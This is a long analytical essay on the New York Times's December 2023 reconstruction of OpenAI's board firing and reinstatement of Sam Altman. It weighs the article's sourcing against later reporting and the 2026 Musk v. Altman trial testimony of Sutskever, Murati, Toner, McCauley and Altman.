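# "Inside OpenAI's Crisis Over the Future of Artificial Intelligence" (The New York Times, December 2023)

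## What the article reported and how it was put together

*Inside OpenAI's Crisis Over the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by Tripp Mickle, Cade Metz, Mike Isaac and Karen Weise, appeared in The New York Times on 9 December 2023. It reconstructs how the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, and how he had won the job back by late on 21 November. The reporters interviewed more than 25 people with knowledge of the events, and wrote that many of the conversations they described had not been reported before.

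The article's central claim is that the firing was the culmination of years of tension at OpenAI between people alarmed by the power of AI and others who saw in it a once-in-a-lifetime chance of profit and prestige. The reporters also concluded from the outcome that Silicon Valley's elite and wealthy corporate interests had the upper hand over how the technology would develop. Weise and Metz (2023), in *The Race to Dominate A.I.*, a Times newsletter of the same day, traced the ouster further back, describing it as "more than a decade in the making".

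### The board that fired Altman

Elon Musk, Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to build AI that would benefit all of humanity. Its board was responsible for holding it to that purpose. The founders planned to fund it with private donations, but within a few years they found that the computing they needed cost far more than donors would give. So after Musk left in 2018, they created a for-profit subsidiary and began raising billions of dollars through it, as Metz, Mickle and Isaac recounted in the Times on 21 November 2023. Altman became chief executive in 2019 and brought in $1 billion from Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion by late 2023.

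That money came with no vote on who ran the company. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI said on its website that each director's fiduciary duty (the legal duty of loyalty and care) was to "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

The board had nine members until three left during 2023: Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and also a director of Microsoft; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Three of the remaining six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Sutskever, the chief scientist; and Greg Brockman, the company's president and chairman of the board. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for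 Security and Emerging Technology.

The board had six members, so removing Altman took four votes. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for it, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever. On a full board of nine, those four votes would have been one short of a majority. The quarrel had helped keep the other seats empty. The directors had vetted four candidates for one seat and could not agree on any of them, two people familiar with the deliberations told Metz and colleagues.

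Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and part of it treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Mickle and colleagues placed Toner in "the effective altruist community that believes A.I. could one day destroy humanity", which attributes one part's worry to the whole movement. The description was probably a little out of date for Toner as well. The Wall Street Journal interviewed her that month, and the interview, reprinted by Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, describes her as a formerly active member of the movement who had begun to distance herself from it in recent years.

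### How the reporters told the story

The article opens at about noon on 17 November, with Altman in a luxury hotel in Las Vegas for the Formula 1 race. He joins a video call expecting only Sutskever and finds the three independent directors there too. They had voted him out the previous afternoon in a 15-minute call. He asks how he can help and promises to support an interim chief executive, but changes his mind within hours.

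Seven sections with headings follow. One covers OpenAI's history, and another, "Tensions Mount", covers the causes of the firing. The other five make up most of the article and recount in order how Altman came back: Microsoft learns of the dismissal, Altman's friends and staff gather at his house, talks with the board fail, nearly the whole workforce threatens to leave, and the two sides agree on a new board and an independent investigation. The article ends with text messages in which Altman and the investor Ron Conway discuss how to clear Altman's name.

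In "Tensions Mount," the article describes several different causes of the crisis. Some directors worried that ChatGPT's success conflicted with building safe AI. The board and Altman disagreed over who should fill its empty seats. In September, Altman met investors in the Middle East about a project to make AI chips, and directors suspected that he was not telling them everything about it. In October, he promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, which Sutskever took as a slight. That same month, Toner and colleagues published a paper that praised Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, for holding back a product. By the directors' account, Altman then tried to turn the other board members against her.

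Only the worry about ChatGPT is clearly about safety, while the others concern candour, board seats and rank. The opening scene also suggests a dispute over candour, since the reporters write that Sutskever and the independent directors "believed Mr. Altman had been dishonest". The article offers two explanations, a clash of philosophies and a loss of trust, but the reporters do not say how much weight each deserves.

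### Who stands behind which claim

The reporters were fairly careful to say how many sources they had for each claim, though they named few of them. The table lists the claims that matter most for the causes of the firing and the argument that followed.

| What the reporters wrote | Whom or what they cited | Reply they printed |
|---|---|---|
| Some directors thought ChatGPT's success was at odds with safe AI | Two people familiar with the directors' thinking | None |
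| The board feared that Altman was not sharing all his plans for the chip project | Three people familiar with the matter | None |
| Sutskever believed that Altman was running down the board to OpenAI executives | Two people with knowledge of the situation | None |
| Sutskever told directors he might quit, and they took it as a choice between him and Altman | Two people with knowledge of the matter | Sutskever's lawyer called the threat to quit "categorically false" |
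| Altman told executives that he had reprimanded Toner over her paper | His email | None |
| Altman told directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | "People with knowledge of the conversations", number not given | An OpenAI spokeswoman said the account "significantly differs" from Altman's recollection |
| Toner told executives that the company's destruction could fit the board's mission | Two people with knowledge of the meeting | None |

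The first row of the table links the central claim to what the directors were thinking, and it rests on two unnamed people. The claim about McCauley is the most damaging to Altman and the most contested. McCauley told the other directors that it was "absolutely false" that she wanted Toner gone. Her denial doesn't establish what Altman had said to them, which is the point OpenAI disputed.

The article quotes few people by name. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who was not involved in the events, comments on the damage to OpenAI's reputation. Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and Altman's mentor, comments on Altman's motives, and the reporters overstated what he told them. Early in the article, they wrote that Altman "is driven by a hunger for power more than by money", and attributed this to a longtime mentor. Several paragraphs later, they quote Graham giving two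 reasons why Altman might work on something that would not make him richer: people who already have enough money often do so, and Altman "likes power". Graham did not rank the two reasons, and "hunger" is the reporters' word.

Some of the article's most vivid details have no attribution, including Altman's widened eyes on the video call and the statement that the four directors had been "whispering behind his back for months". The call was public knowledge within a day. Brockman, who had not been on it, described it on X, as Fortune (2023) reported on 18 November. An earlier Washington Post account by De Vynck, Tiku and Verma opened with the same noon call.

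Quoted dialogue needs some caution too. Mickle and colleagues quote Toner as telling the executives, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." In November, Metz and colleagues had paraphrased the remark, citing three people who were on the call. In Kanebridge News the words are "That would actually be consistent with the mission", and Toner explains that she was answering what she took to be an intimidation tactic by a lawyer for the company. The three accounts agree on the substance, but the exact words are somebody's recollection, and the same is probably true of most of the spoken lines in the article.

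### What other reporting of those weeks added

The Times had framed the affair as a conflict of ideas from the start. Metz's first story on the causes ran under a subheading about a "philosophical rift" among the people building AI. It also reported a more personal grievance, Sutskever's objection to what he saw as his diminished role. The News International relayed the story on 20 November as *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI* (2023). The Atlantic's account, by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, was similar. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote the same day that he read it as strong support for the theory that the firing came from disagreement over speed to market and safety.

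The Times's story of 21 November shifted the focus to the boardroom. Willison called it the first reporting he had seen with "a glimmer of an explanation". The story already contained much of the December article's section on causes: the fight over the vacant board seats, the row over Toner's paper, and Altman's email, which the reporters had seen.

The December story leaves out two things from the November one that bear on its argument. Three people told Metz and colleagues that in 2021 a senior scientist, who then left to form Anthropic, had gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. Anthropic denied any such attempt. If it happened, it would be the best evidence in either story that the tensions were years old. The November story also reports that Sutskever was among the senior leaders who discussed removing Toner after her paper came out, and that he did not change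 sides until shortly afterwards. That fits poorly with the idea that Sutskever and the independent directors had been talking privately for months.

Bloomberg published its own reconstruction on 8 December, the day before the Times, and The Star reprinted it as *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023). Bloomberg's sources dated the directors' talk of removing Altman to "earlier in the fall". They also supplied the words that Altman had allegedly attributed to McCauley ("Helen's obviously got to go"). They said that Altman, while negotiating his return, offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, an offer the Times did not report. The board hesitated because an apology for one incident might make it look like the sole reason for the firing.

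The Washington Post added the most to the Times's account. Nitasha Tiku reported, also on 8 December, that a small number of senior OpenAI leaders had complained to the board about Altman that autumn. Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* reproduces long passages of her report. According to two people familiar with the board's thinking, these leaders, some of whom managed large teams, alleged that Altman had been psychologically abusive and had pitted employees against one another. The directors did not use the word abuse, but the complaints led them to review Altman's conduct. They weighed the devotion he inspired in parts of the company against the risk of losing key people who found him toxic. Several employees told them that they feared retaliation. Tiku's sources called the complaints a major factor in the firing. Mickle and colleagues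 covered the matter in one sentence, which said that other employees had also complained.

Of these pieces, only the Journal's interview had a director who voted for the firing explain it on the record. Toner declined to give specifics but said the board wanted Altman gone because it did not trust him, not because of safety. She was defending her own decision, but her account, available to readers that December, contradicted the Times's central claim.

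The Times reporters left out another theory circulating about the dismissal. Reuters had reported in November that researchers had warned the board about a possible breakthrough called Q*, a model that could solve some school-level mathematics. The Express Tribune ran the story as *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*. Several sources later doubted that the warning had anything to do with the dismissal, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

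The agreement between these accounts is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people may well have spoken to all three outlets. The Times, Bloomberg and the Post each cited unnamed people familiar with the directors' thinking, and there were only four of those directors.

### The Times's lawsuit

On 27 December 2023, eighteen days after the article appeared, the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, alleging that they had used millions of its articles to train chatbots. Grynbaum and Mac (2023), who covered the suit for the paper, reported that the Times had approached both companies in April and that the talks had produced no resolution. The newspaper was therefore already in dispute with OpenAI while its reporters were covering the crisis. The New Indian Express' *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported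 that the US Justice Department took OpenAI's side in September 2026. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment two months later. The suit is no evidence that the article is slanted. Bloomberg and the Journal gave much the same account of Altman's calls to the directors, and the Times printed OpenAI's reply.

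### What the reporters could not yet know

The directors had said almost nothing in public. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said about the removal, and they told the executives they could not elaborate for legal reasons. The independent investigation had barely begun. According to The Star, OpenAI's chairman announced only on 8 December that two lawyers from WilmerHale would lead it, and OpenAI did not summarise the results until March 2024.

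Sutskever's 52-page memo criticising Altman, which he had sent to the independent directors that autumn, was also still secret. The Times reporters knew that Sutskever was unhappy and had some idea why, but they had no sign that he had put his criticisms in writing.

Their largest gap concerns Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, whom the board named interim chief executive. In the article she phones Microsoft minutes before the announcement, cannot tell its chief executive, Satya Nadella, why the board has acted, and by the next day has joined the supporters at Altman's house. She comes across as having been taken by surprise. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who keeps an index of the coverage, lists a 2024 Times story headlined "Key OpenAI Executive Played a Pivotal Role in Sam Altman's Ouster". The executive was Murati, who had brought questions about Altman's management to the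 board before it fired him.

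## Why the board dismissed Altman: the parts played by Sutskever, Murati and Toner

### Sutskever and the 52-page memo

In Mickle and colleagues' account, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had the most personal motives of the four directors who voted Altman out. He feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and he felt slighted when Altman promoted a colleague to his level in October 2023. The reporters also wrote that he threatened to quit, which his lawyer denied. A reader could easily conclude that the promotion turned him against Altman.

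Sutskever's testimony makes it unlikely that the promotion turned him against Altman. On 1 October 2025 lawyers questioned him under oath for Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose. One of OpenAI's lawyers asked how long he had been considering Altman's removal, and he said at least a year, which goes back to about November 2022, nearly a year before the promotion. He wouldn't call it planning, because removing Altman hadn't been feasible for most of that time. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he had one after directors left in 2023.

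The promotion may still have affected the timing. In the memo he later wrote, Sutskever accused Altman of lying and of pitting him against Jakub Pachocki, who was probably the researcher in the Times's story. When the lawyer asked what the lie had been, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal had published a similar account in March 2025, in an excerpt from her book on Altman. According to a summary by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, Altman promised both men that they could direct the company's research, and months of work were lost in the confusion. Sutskever called this lying, but a more sympathetic colleague might have called it an unwillingness to choose between two valued researchers. Either way, he was complaining about Altman's conduct, whereas the Times reported only hurt pride.

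Sutskever made the first approach to the independent directors. According to Hagey, whose account Al-Sibai summarised in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, he placed a rare call to Toner and suggested that she talk to Murati. He told Toner that he had similar concerns only after Murati had described her own troubles with Altman. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that Toner agreed in her court testimony that his approach was the starting point. Hagey's sources said the directors had worried that Sutskever was a spy testing their loyalty.

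After several discussions, one of the independent directors asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever thought it was most likely D'Angelo, though it might have been all three together. In response he wrote the 52-page memo, whose first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He had already told the directors this, and he testified that he thought termination was the right response. He was therefore collecting evidence for a conclusion he had already reached, and the directors who asked for the evidence knew what it was meant to support.

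Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear". The Times had reported that the directors shared this fear and acted quickly and secretly so that Altman could not rally his network against them. Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

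At the trial in Oakland, California, Sutskever confirmed on 11 May 2026 that he had written the memo about Altman, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He called the situation a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). The phrase is odd for a plan that had four votes out of six, but it fits his belief that Altman would stop the discussions if he heard of them.

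### Murati as the source of the evidence

Most, perhaps all, of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, who had been unhappy with Altman for some time. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints, dated 30 September 2022, that she apparently gave to Altman himself. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people caused chaos, and that the company talked about focus while trying to do everything fast. She objected to a $100 million revenue target that, she said, Altman wanted OpenAI to reach by whatever means. She also asked him to bring his concerns directly to her so that she would not hear them from others.

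Almost all of this is about how Altman ran the company. The more serious charge, from 2023, is that he pressed Murati not to share her feedback with the board. According to Hagey, he responded to her criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, week after week, until she promised not to share it. The memo covers these meetings under the heading "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". If Altman did set that condition, he was restricting what the board could learn from his own chief technology officer, and the board had good reason to object, because its job was to supervise him.

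After its December article, the Times reported in March 2024 that Murati had written a private memo to Altman questioning his leadership and had taken her concerns to the board, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024). The same report said the directors feared that Murati and Sutskever might leave because of Altman and that other talent would follow. They were therefore worried about losing Sutskever, whether or not he had threatened to leave.

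Murati replied on X that the board had asked her for feedback and that she had told it only what she had already told Altman. She said she had never supported the dismissal and had "fought the actions aggressively". She accused the former directors of trying to "scapegoat me with anonymous and misleading claims". Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) quoted those words when she resigned that September.

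Her reply is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony. He thought she had given him, among other things, text messages between Altman and Brockman, and passing on a chief executive's private messages goes well beyond repeating old feedback. She may not have known what he would do with them. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, but he had no definite memory of doing so.

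The jury watched Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. She said that Altman was at times deceptive with her and that she was concerned about his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", Khaleej Times reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She stood by her earlier criticisms but called them "completely management related". She had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she thought people could not trust the board's process for removing him.

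The directors concluded from Murati's evidence that Altman should be dismissed, but Murati says she did not share that conclusion. A person can consistently report a superior's faults without wanting the superior dismissed. Toner testified that the directors' conversations with Murati had been "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam", and complained that Murati had shown no interest in telling her staff so. According to Hagey, the directors asked Murati to take over as interim chief executive without telling her why they had dismissed Altman. That would explain why, in the December article, she has no answer for Microsoft's chief executive. It would also mean that the directors had not secured Murati's support, which they needed more than anyone else's.

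### How well Sutskever had checked

OpenAI's lawyer spent much of the deposition asking what Sutskever had done to verify the memo, and he had done very little. For example, he had written that Y Combinator, which Altman ran before OpenAI, had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and setting people against each other. He heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also took from Murati a claim about how Brockman had left the payments company Stripe, and did not ask Brockman. Altman had allegedly misreported a company lawyer's opinion on a safety review to Murati, and Sutskever did not ask the lawyer either. He said it had not occurred to him to question the people named because he "fully believed" what Murati told him.

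The memo named people the directors might want to speak to, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had spoken to them. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He did not say that he now thought the charges were false. When the lawyer asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view of the safety-review episode, he said no.

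Some of this evidence has since become stronger. Murati has described her own dealings with Altman under oath, so that part no longer depends on Sutskever's word. According to Hagey, Murati also checked the story about the safety review with the lawyer, who told her he had never said what Altman attributed to him. The Y Combinator story is still third-hand. A large share of the 52 pages of examples came through one person, though their length can make them look like the testimony of many people.

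The directors had other evidence, including what senior staff told them that autumn and what they had seen of Altman themselves. The most important episode they had witnessed concerned Toner.

### Toner's paper and her seat

*Decoding Intentions*, the paper that Toner and her colleagues published in October 2023, is a policy study of how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Little of it is about OpenAI. It proposes using costly signals, which CSET, the Georgetown centre where Toner works, defines as statements or actions that will harm the sender if it backs down. The harm can be political, reputational or financial.

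The paper describes four ways of creating that cost. A government or company can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink money at the start, for instance into testing facilities. It can accept installment costs, which fall due later, such as those of continuing verification. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it pays up front but may later offset, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret. Toner and her co-authors applied these categories to military AI, to governments' promises about AI and democratic values, and to companies that release large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

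The trouble came from the paper's case study on companies, which compared two attempts to signal a commitment to safety. OpenAI had published a "system card", a document on a model's risks and testing, alongside GPT-4. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similarly capable. In the paper's terms, Anthropic had accepted an installment cost by giving up possible future revenue, which made its commitment more credible. It had also avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". The paper was less favorable to OpenAI's system card. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* noted that the paper mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", the tricks users employ to get around a model's safety rules.

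This is a reasonable application of the theory, since publishing a document costs much less than delaying a product. But Toner, a director of OpenAI, had put her name to the view that a competitor's promises were more believable. Sutskever, who helped her remove Altman soon after the paper came out, testified that he found it strange and that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. Toner could reply that OpenAI's directors owed their duty to humanity rather than to investors. Even so, a director who doubts her company's commitment to safety would normally raise her doubts with the board before publishing them.

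There is little dispute about what happened next. Altman called Toner and told her that the paper "could cause problems" because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was already investigating OpenAI's use of data. She said the paper was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board, which he accepted. Toner described the same concern in her testimony. In his email to OpenAI's executives about the reprimand, Altman wrote that he did not feel they were "on the same page on the damage of all this".

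Altman allegedly said in the calls he made next that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley called that "absolutely false" when the other directors asked her. OpenAI's spokeswoman said Altman remembered the calls differently but did not say what he recalled.

According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave. Sutskever partly agreed. He said in his deposition that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave and that "at least at one point, I expressed support", though he did not remember the specifics of the conversation. His testimony confirms one of the Times's less flattering details about him, since Metz and colleagues had reported in November 2023 that he took part in such discussions.

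If removing Toner took four of the board's six votes, as removing Altman did, Altman would have needed McCauley or D'Angelo as well as Brockman and Sutskever. Telling Sutskever that McCauley was already in favour would have made the removal look almost settled. This gives Altman a motive to lie but doesn't prove that he did, since he could have mistaken a vague remark of McCauley's for agreement. The directors' version is still more likely because McCauley flatly denied it, particularly as OpenAI offered no other account of the calls in its reply.

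thezvi considers this episode sufficient grounds for dismissal on its own. It probably also made the directors readier to believe the rest. Sutskever and Murati were telling them that Altman set his executives against one another, and now some of them believed that he was doing it to the board.

### The directors' reasons and Altman's reply

Toner and McCauley gave their reasons in recorded testimony that the jury saw on 6 and 7 May 2026. Toner said the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", and that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little about what the company was doing. Her explanation had changed little since May 2024, when she publicly accused Altman of withholding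 information from the board for years, as Fortune (2024) reported. She also rejected the theory at the time that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors.

According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She traced the company's "repeated crisis events" to Altman's behaviour. The directors doubted they could trust what he told them, and were hearing that others at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty. Atkins (2026) summarised this as a "toxic culture of lying" in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*.

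Both women described an accumulation of problems, and neither gave the October promotion or Toner's paper as the reason. One problem, which the Times's December article did not mention, involved the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies. Altman legally owned the fund, and by Hagey's account a director came across the first hint of a problem by chance in the summer of 2023. The board took months to establish who owned it. OpenAI has called the arrangement temporary.

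Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). When Molo told him that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he said he had heard people say that. He was more definite about his dismissal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, adding that he felt badly about "the misunderstandings" (Luciano-Adams, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, 2026). He called the dismissal "an incredible betrayal". His lawyer told reporters afterwards that the other side's case amounted to character assassination.

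Altman's denial concerns his intent. He could have told Sutskever something untrue about McCauley, or left the board uninformed about ChatGPT, without meaning to deceive anyone. The directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on what he told them, and a chief executive can cause that problem through carelessness as well as deliberate deception. But Toner and McCauley used words such as "lies" and "dishonesty", which do imply intent, and on that point the jury had the two directors' inference to weigh against his denial.

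Every witness had something at stake. Altman was defending his job, since Musk had asked the court to remove him. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats over the decision they were explaining, and the jury saw the parts of their depositions that the lawyers chose to play. OpenAI's lawyer hinted at a motive for Toner, who had once had ties to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. This remote connection is weak evidence of bias, and it has no bearing on what Altman said about McCauley. Murati, whose testimony helped the directors' case more than her public statements had, now runs her own AI start-up.

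Shivon Zilis, a former director who left the board before it voted to dismiss Altman, considered him a friend but testified that she had had doubts about his candour. One of these doubts concerned a proposed contract with Helion, a nuclear-fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Both men had disclosed their investments and did not vote on the contract, but she thought the deal came out of nowhere. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence adds little on a disputed point.

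Sutskever had a financial reason to protect OpenAI when he testified. Although he had started a competing company by then, he estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had also publicly expressed regret for the dismissal within three days. He nevertheless confirmed under oath that he had written the memo and that its opening charge had been his view at the time.

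## How the dismissal was reversed in five days

On a podcast in 2024, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure in itself. Luciano-Adams reported that Musk's lawyer played the clip to the jury. Four votes were enough to fire Altman, but the directors could not make OpenAI's staff work for his replacement or stop Microsoft from hiring anyone who left.

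### Thursday and Friday: the dismissal

The directors had the advantage of surprise at first. All four signed a document on 16 November that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive, according to Field. They told Murati that night. She warned Microsoft the next day, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman, according to the technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck".

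Secrecy also left nobody outside the board ready to defend the decision. The directors said publicly that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, as Fortune (2023) reported. They didn't say what he had concealed, so people could imagine anything from a careless omission to fraud. When Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, phoned D'Angelo and asked whether there was anything nefarious, D'Angelo said no and otherwise spoke only in generalities. By Saturday Nadella was confident enough of Altman's innocence to back him.

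The directors were following the advice of OpenAI's outside lawyer. The advice was defensible, because a detailed accusation of lying could have led to a defamation claim and would probably have exposed Murati as a source. But it meant the directors had to ask staff to take their word against that of a popular chief executive.

That afternoon, the directors dialled into a meeting with about 15 executives and said Altman had lied to them, but gave no details. "This is a coup," one employee shouted, according to Mickle and colleagues. The executives said they would all leave unless the directors resigned that night. Brockman had already quit, and by the end of the day Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had too. Altman considered founding a new company until two friends, Ron Conway and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, urged him to fight for his old job.

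### What the directors owed the mission and the company

At the same meeting, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duty. "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die," he said. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Sutskever gave a similar account in his deposition. He recalled the executives saying that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He thought Toner's reply was even more direct than his paraphrase of it.

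Toner's remark was correct as a statement of principle. OpenAI's directors owed their loyalty to the nonprofit's purpose, and the business was only a means to it. If they came to believe that the business was making AI more dangerous for humanity, they would have to consider closing it. Directors of an ordinary company owe their duty to the corporation and its shareholders, so they would find it very hard to justify letting a thriving business collapse.

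Kwon's argument still had merit, because directors also owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and weigh the consequences of their decisions. A nonprofit that exists to build safe AI can do little without researchers and computers. To defend the collapse of OpenAI, the directors would have needed reasons to think that the mission would fare better with no OpenAI than with one led by Altman, and the dishonesty they accused him of was not enough to show that.

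Sutskever took a position between the two. He testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would fit the mission, but that at that point the answer was "definitely 'No' for me". He had not expected to face the question when he voted for the dismissal. He denied Hagey's account that he had expected the staff to cheer, but said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

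### Saturday: the directors ask for help

Just before 8 a.m. on 18 November, D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman and asked him to help stabilise the company. Customers were considering rival suppliers, and Google was already trying to recruit OpenAI's staff. The call gave Altman a lot of leverage because it showed that the directors could not manage without him, less than a day after they had dismissed him.

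More than two dozen supporters gathered at Altman's house in San Francisco that day to press for his return. Murati joined them and told the board that she could no longer serve as interim chief executive. When Altman posted on X that he loved OpenAI's employees, she and dozens of others replied with coloured hearts, so the directors could see how little support they had.

Microsoft was also preparing an alternative. That morning, Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea." At 8:25 p.m. he forwarded a message in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers on Monday morning. This gave Altman somewhere to take his staff a full day before the public knew about it.

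The directors wanted new board members who could control Altman if he came back. Both sides approved of Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and he agreed to help them negotiate. The directors also began looking for another interim chief executive in case the talks failed.

The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which the Times article does not mention. Sutskever testified that on Saturday, or possibly Sunday, Toner told the other directors of a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who had both left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020. The Information, a technology news site, noted that the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever said Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles,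 and the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

After the deposition became public, Toner wrote on X that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen and that she disagreed with his recollection of the other directors, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He had testified that he did not know which side approached the other, so her denial about the call doesn't contradict him. Their accounts do conflict on what the directors thought of the idea.

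Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were, but Microsoft was probably one of them. A 2019 OpenAI memo, which GeekWire found in the court filings, shows that Microsoft's investment gave it an effective veto over any merger. The directors could dismiss Altman without asking Microsoft, but they would probably have needed Microsoft's consent to hand the company to Anthropic.

### Sunday: the talks fail and Microsoft makes its offer

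On 19 November Altman's side gave the directors until 10 a.m. to step down and threatened a mass departure if they refused. Altman came to the office, expecting the board to announce his return that day. The independent directors attended meetings from their homes throughout the day. They said they would take him back if the two sides agreed on new directors, but the sides could not agree on who the new directors should be, whether Altman should sit on the board, or whether a law firm should review his leadership.

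The staff stayed after the deadline passed. At that point the directors had some reason to doubt the threat, since employees who resigned would give up their shares and the computing power their research needed.

Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning. Altman asked her whether things were going well or badly ("satya and others anxious"). She answered, "Directionally very bad." The directors had told her why he could not be chief executive, and they wanted a replacement that night, a "rando twitch guy". Altman offered to walk away if that would help, and asked why the board had been saying all weekend that it wanted him back. Field put the exchange at about 2:30 a.m. on Monday. It was probably Sunday evening in San Francisco, because Altman learned of the new chief executive before he left the office that night.

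The new interim chief executive was Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who had argued publicly for developing AI slowly. His views suited a board worried about safety, but when he called a staff meeting that night, only about a dozen people came, and others filled the company's internal chat with middle-finger emojis. The directors issued a firmer statement, calling the dismissal "the only path" to defend OpenAI's mission and saying Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their supervision, but they still gave no examples. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on the statement.

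Just before midnight, Nadella announced on X that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new lab and that other OpenAI employees could join them. Microsoft had estimated that hiring the staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion. At trial, Nadella acknowledged a figure of up to $29 billion (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*).

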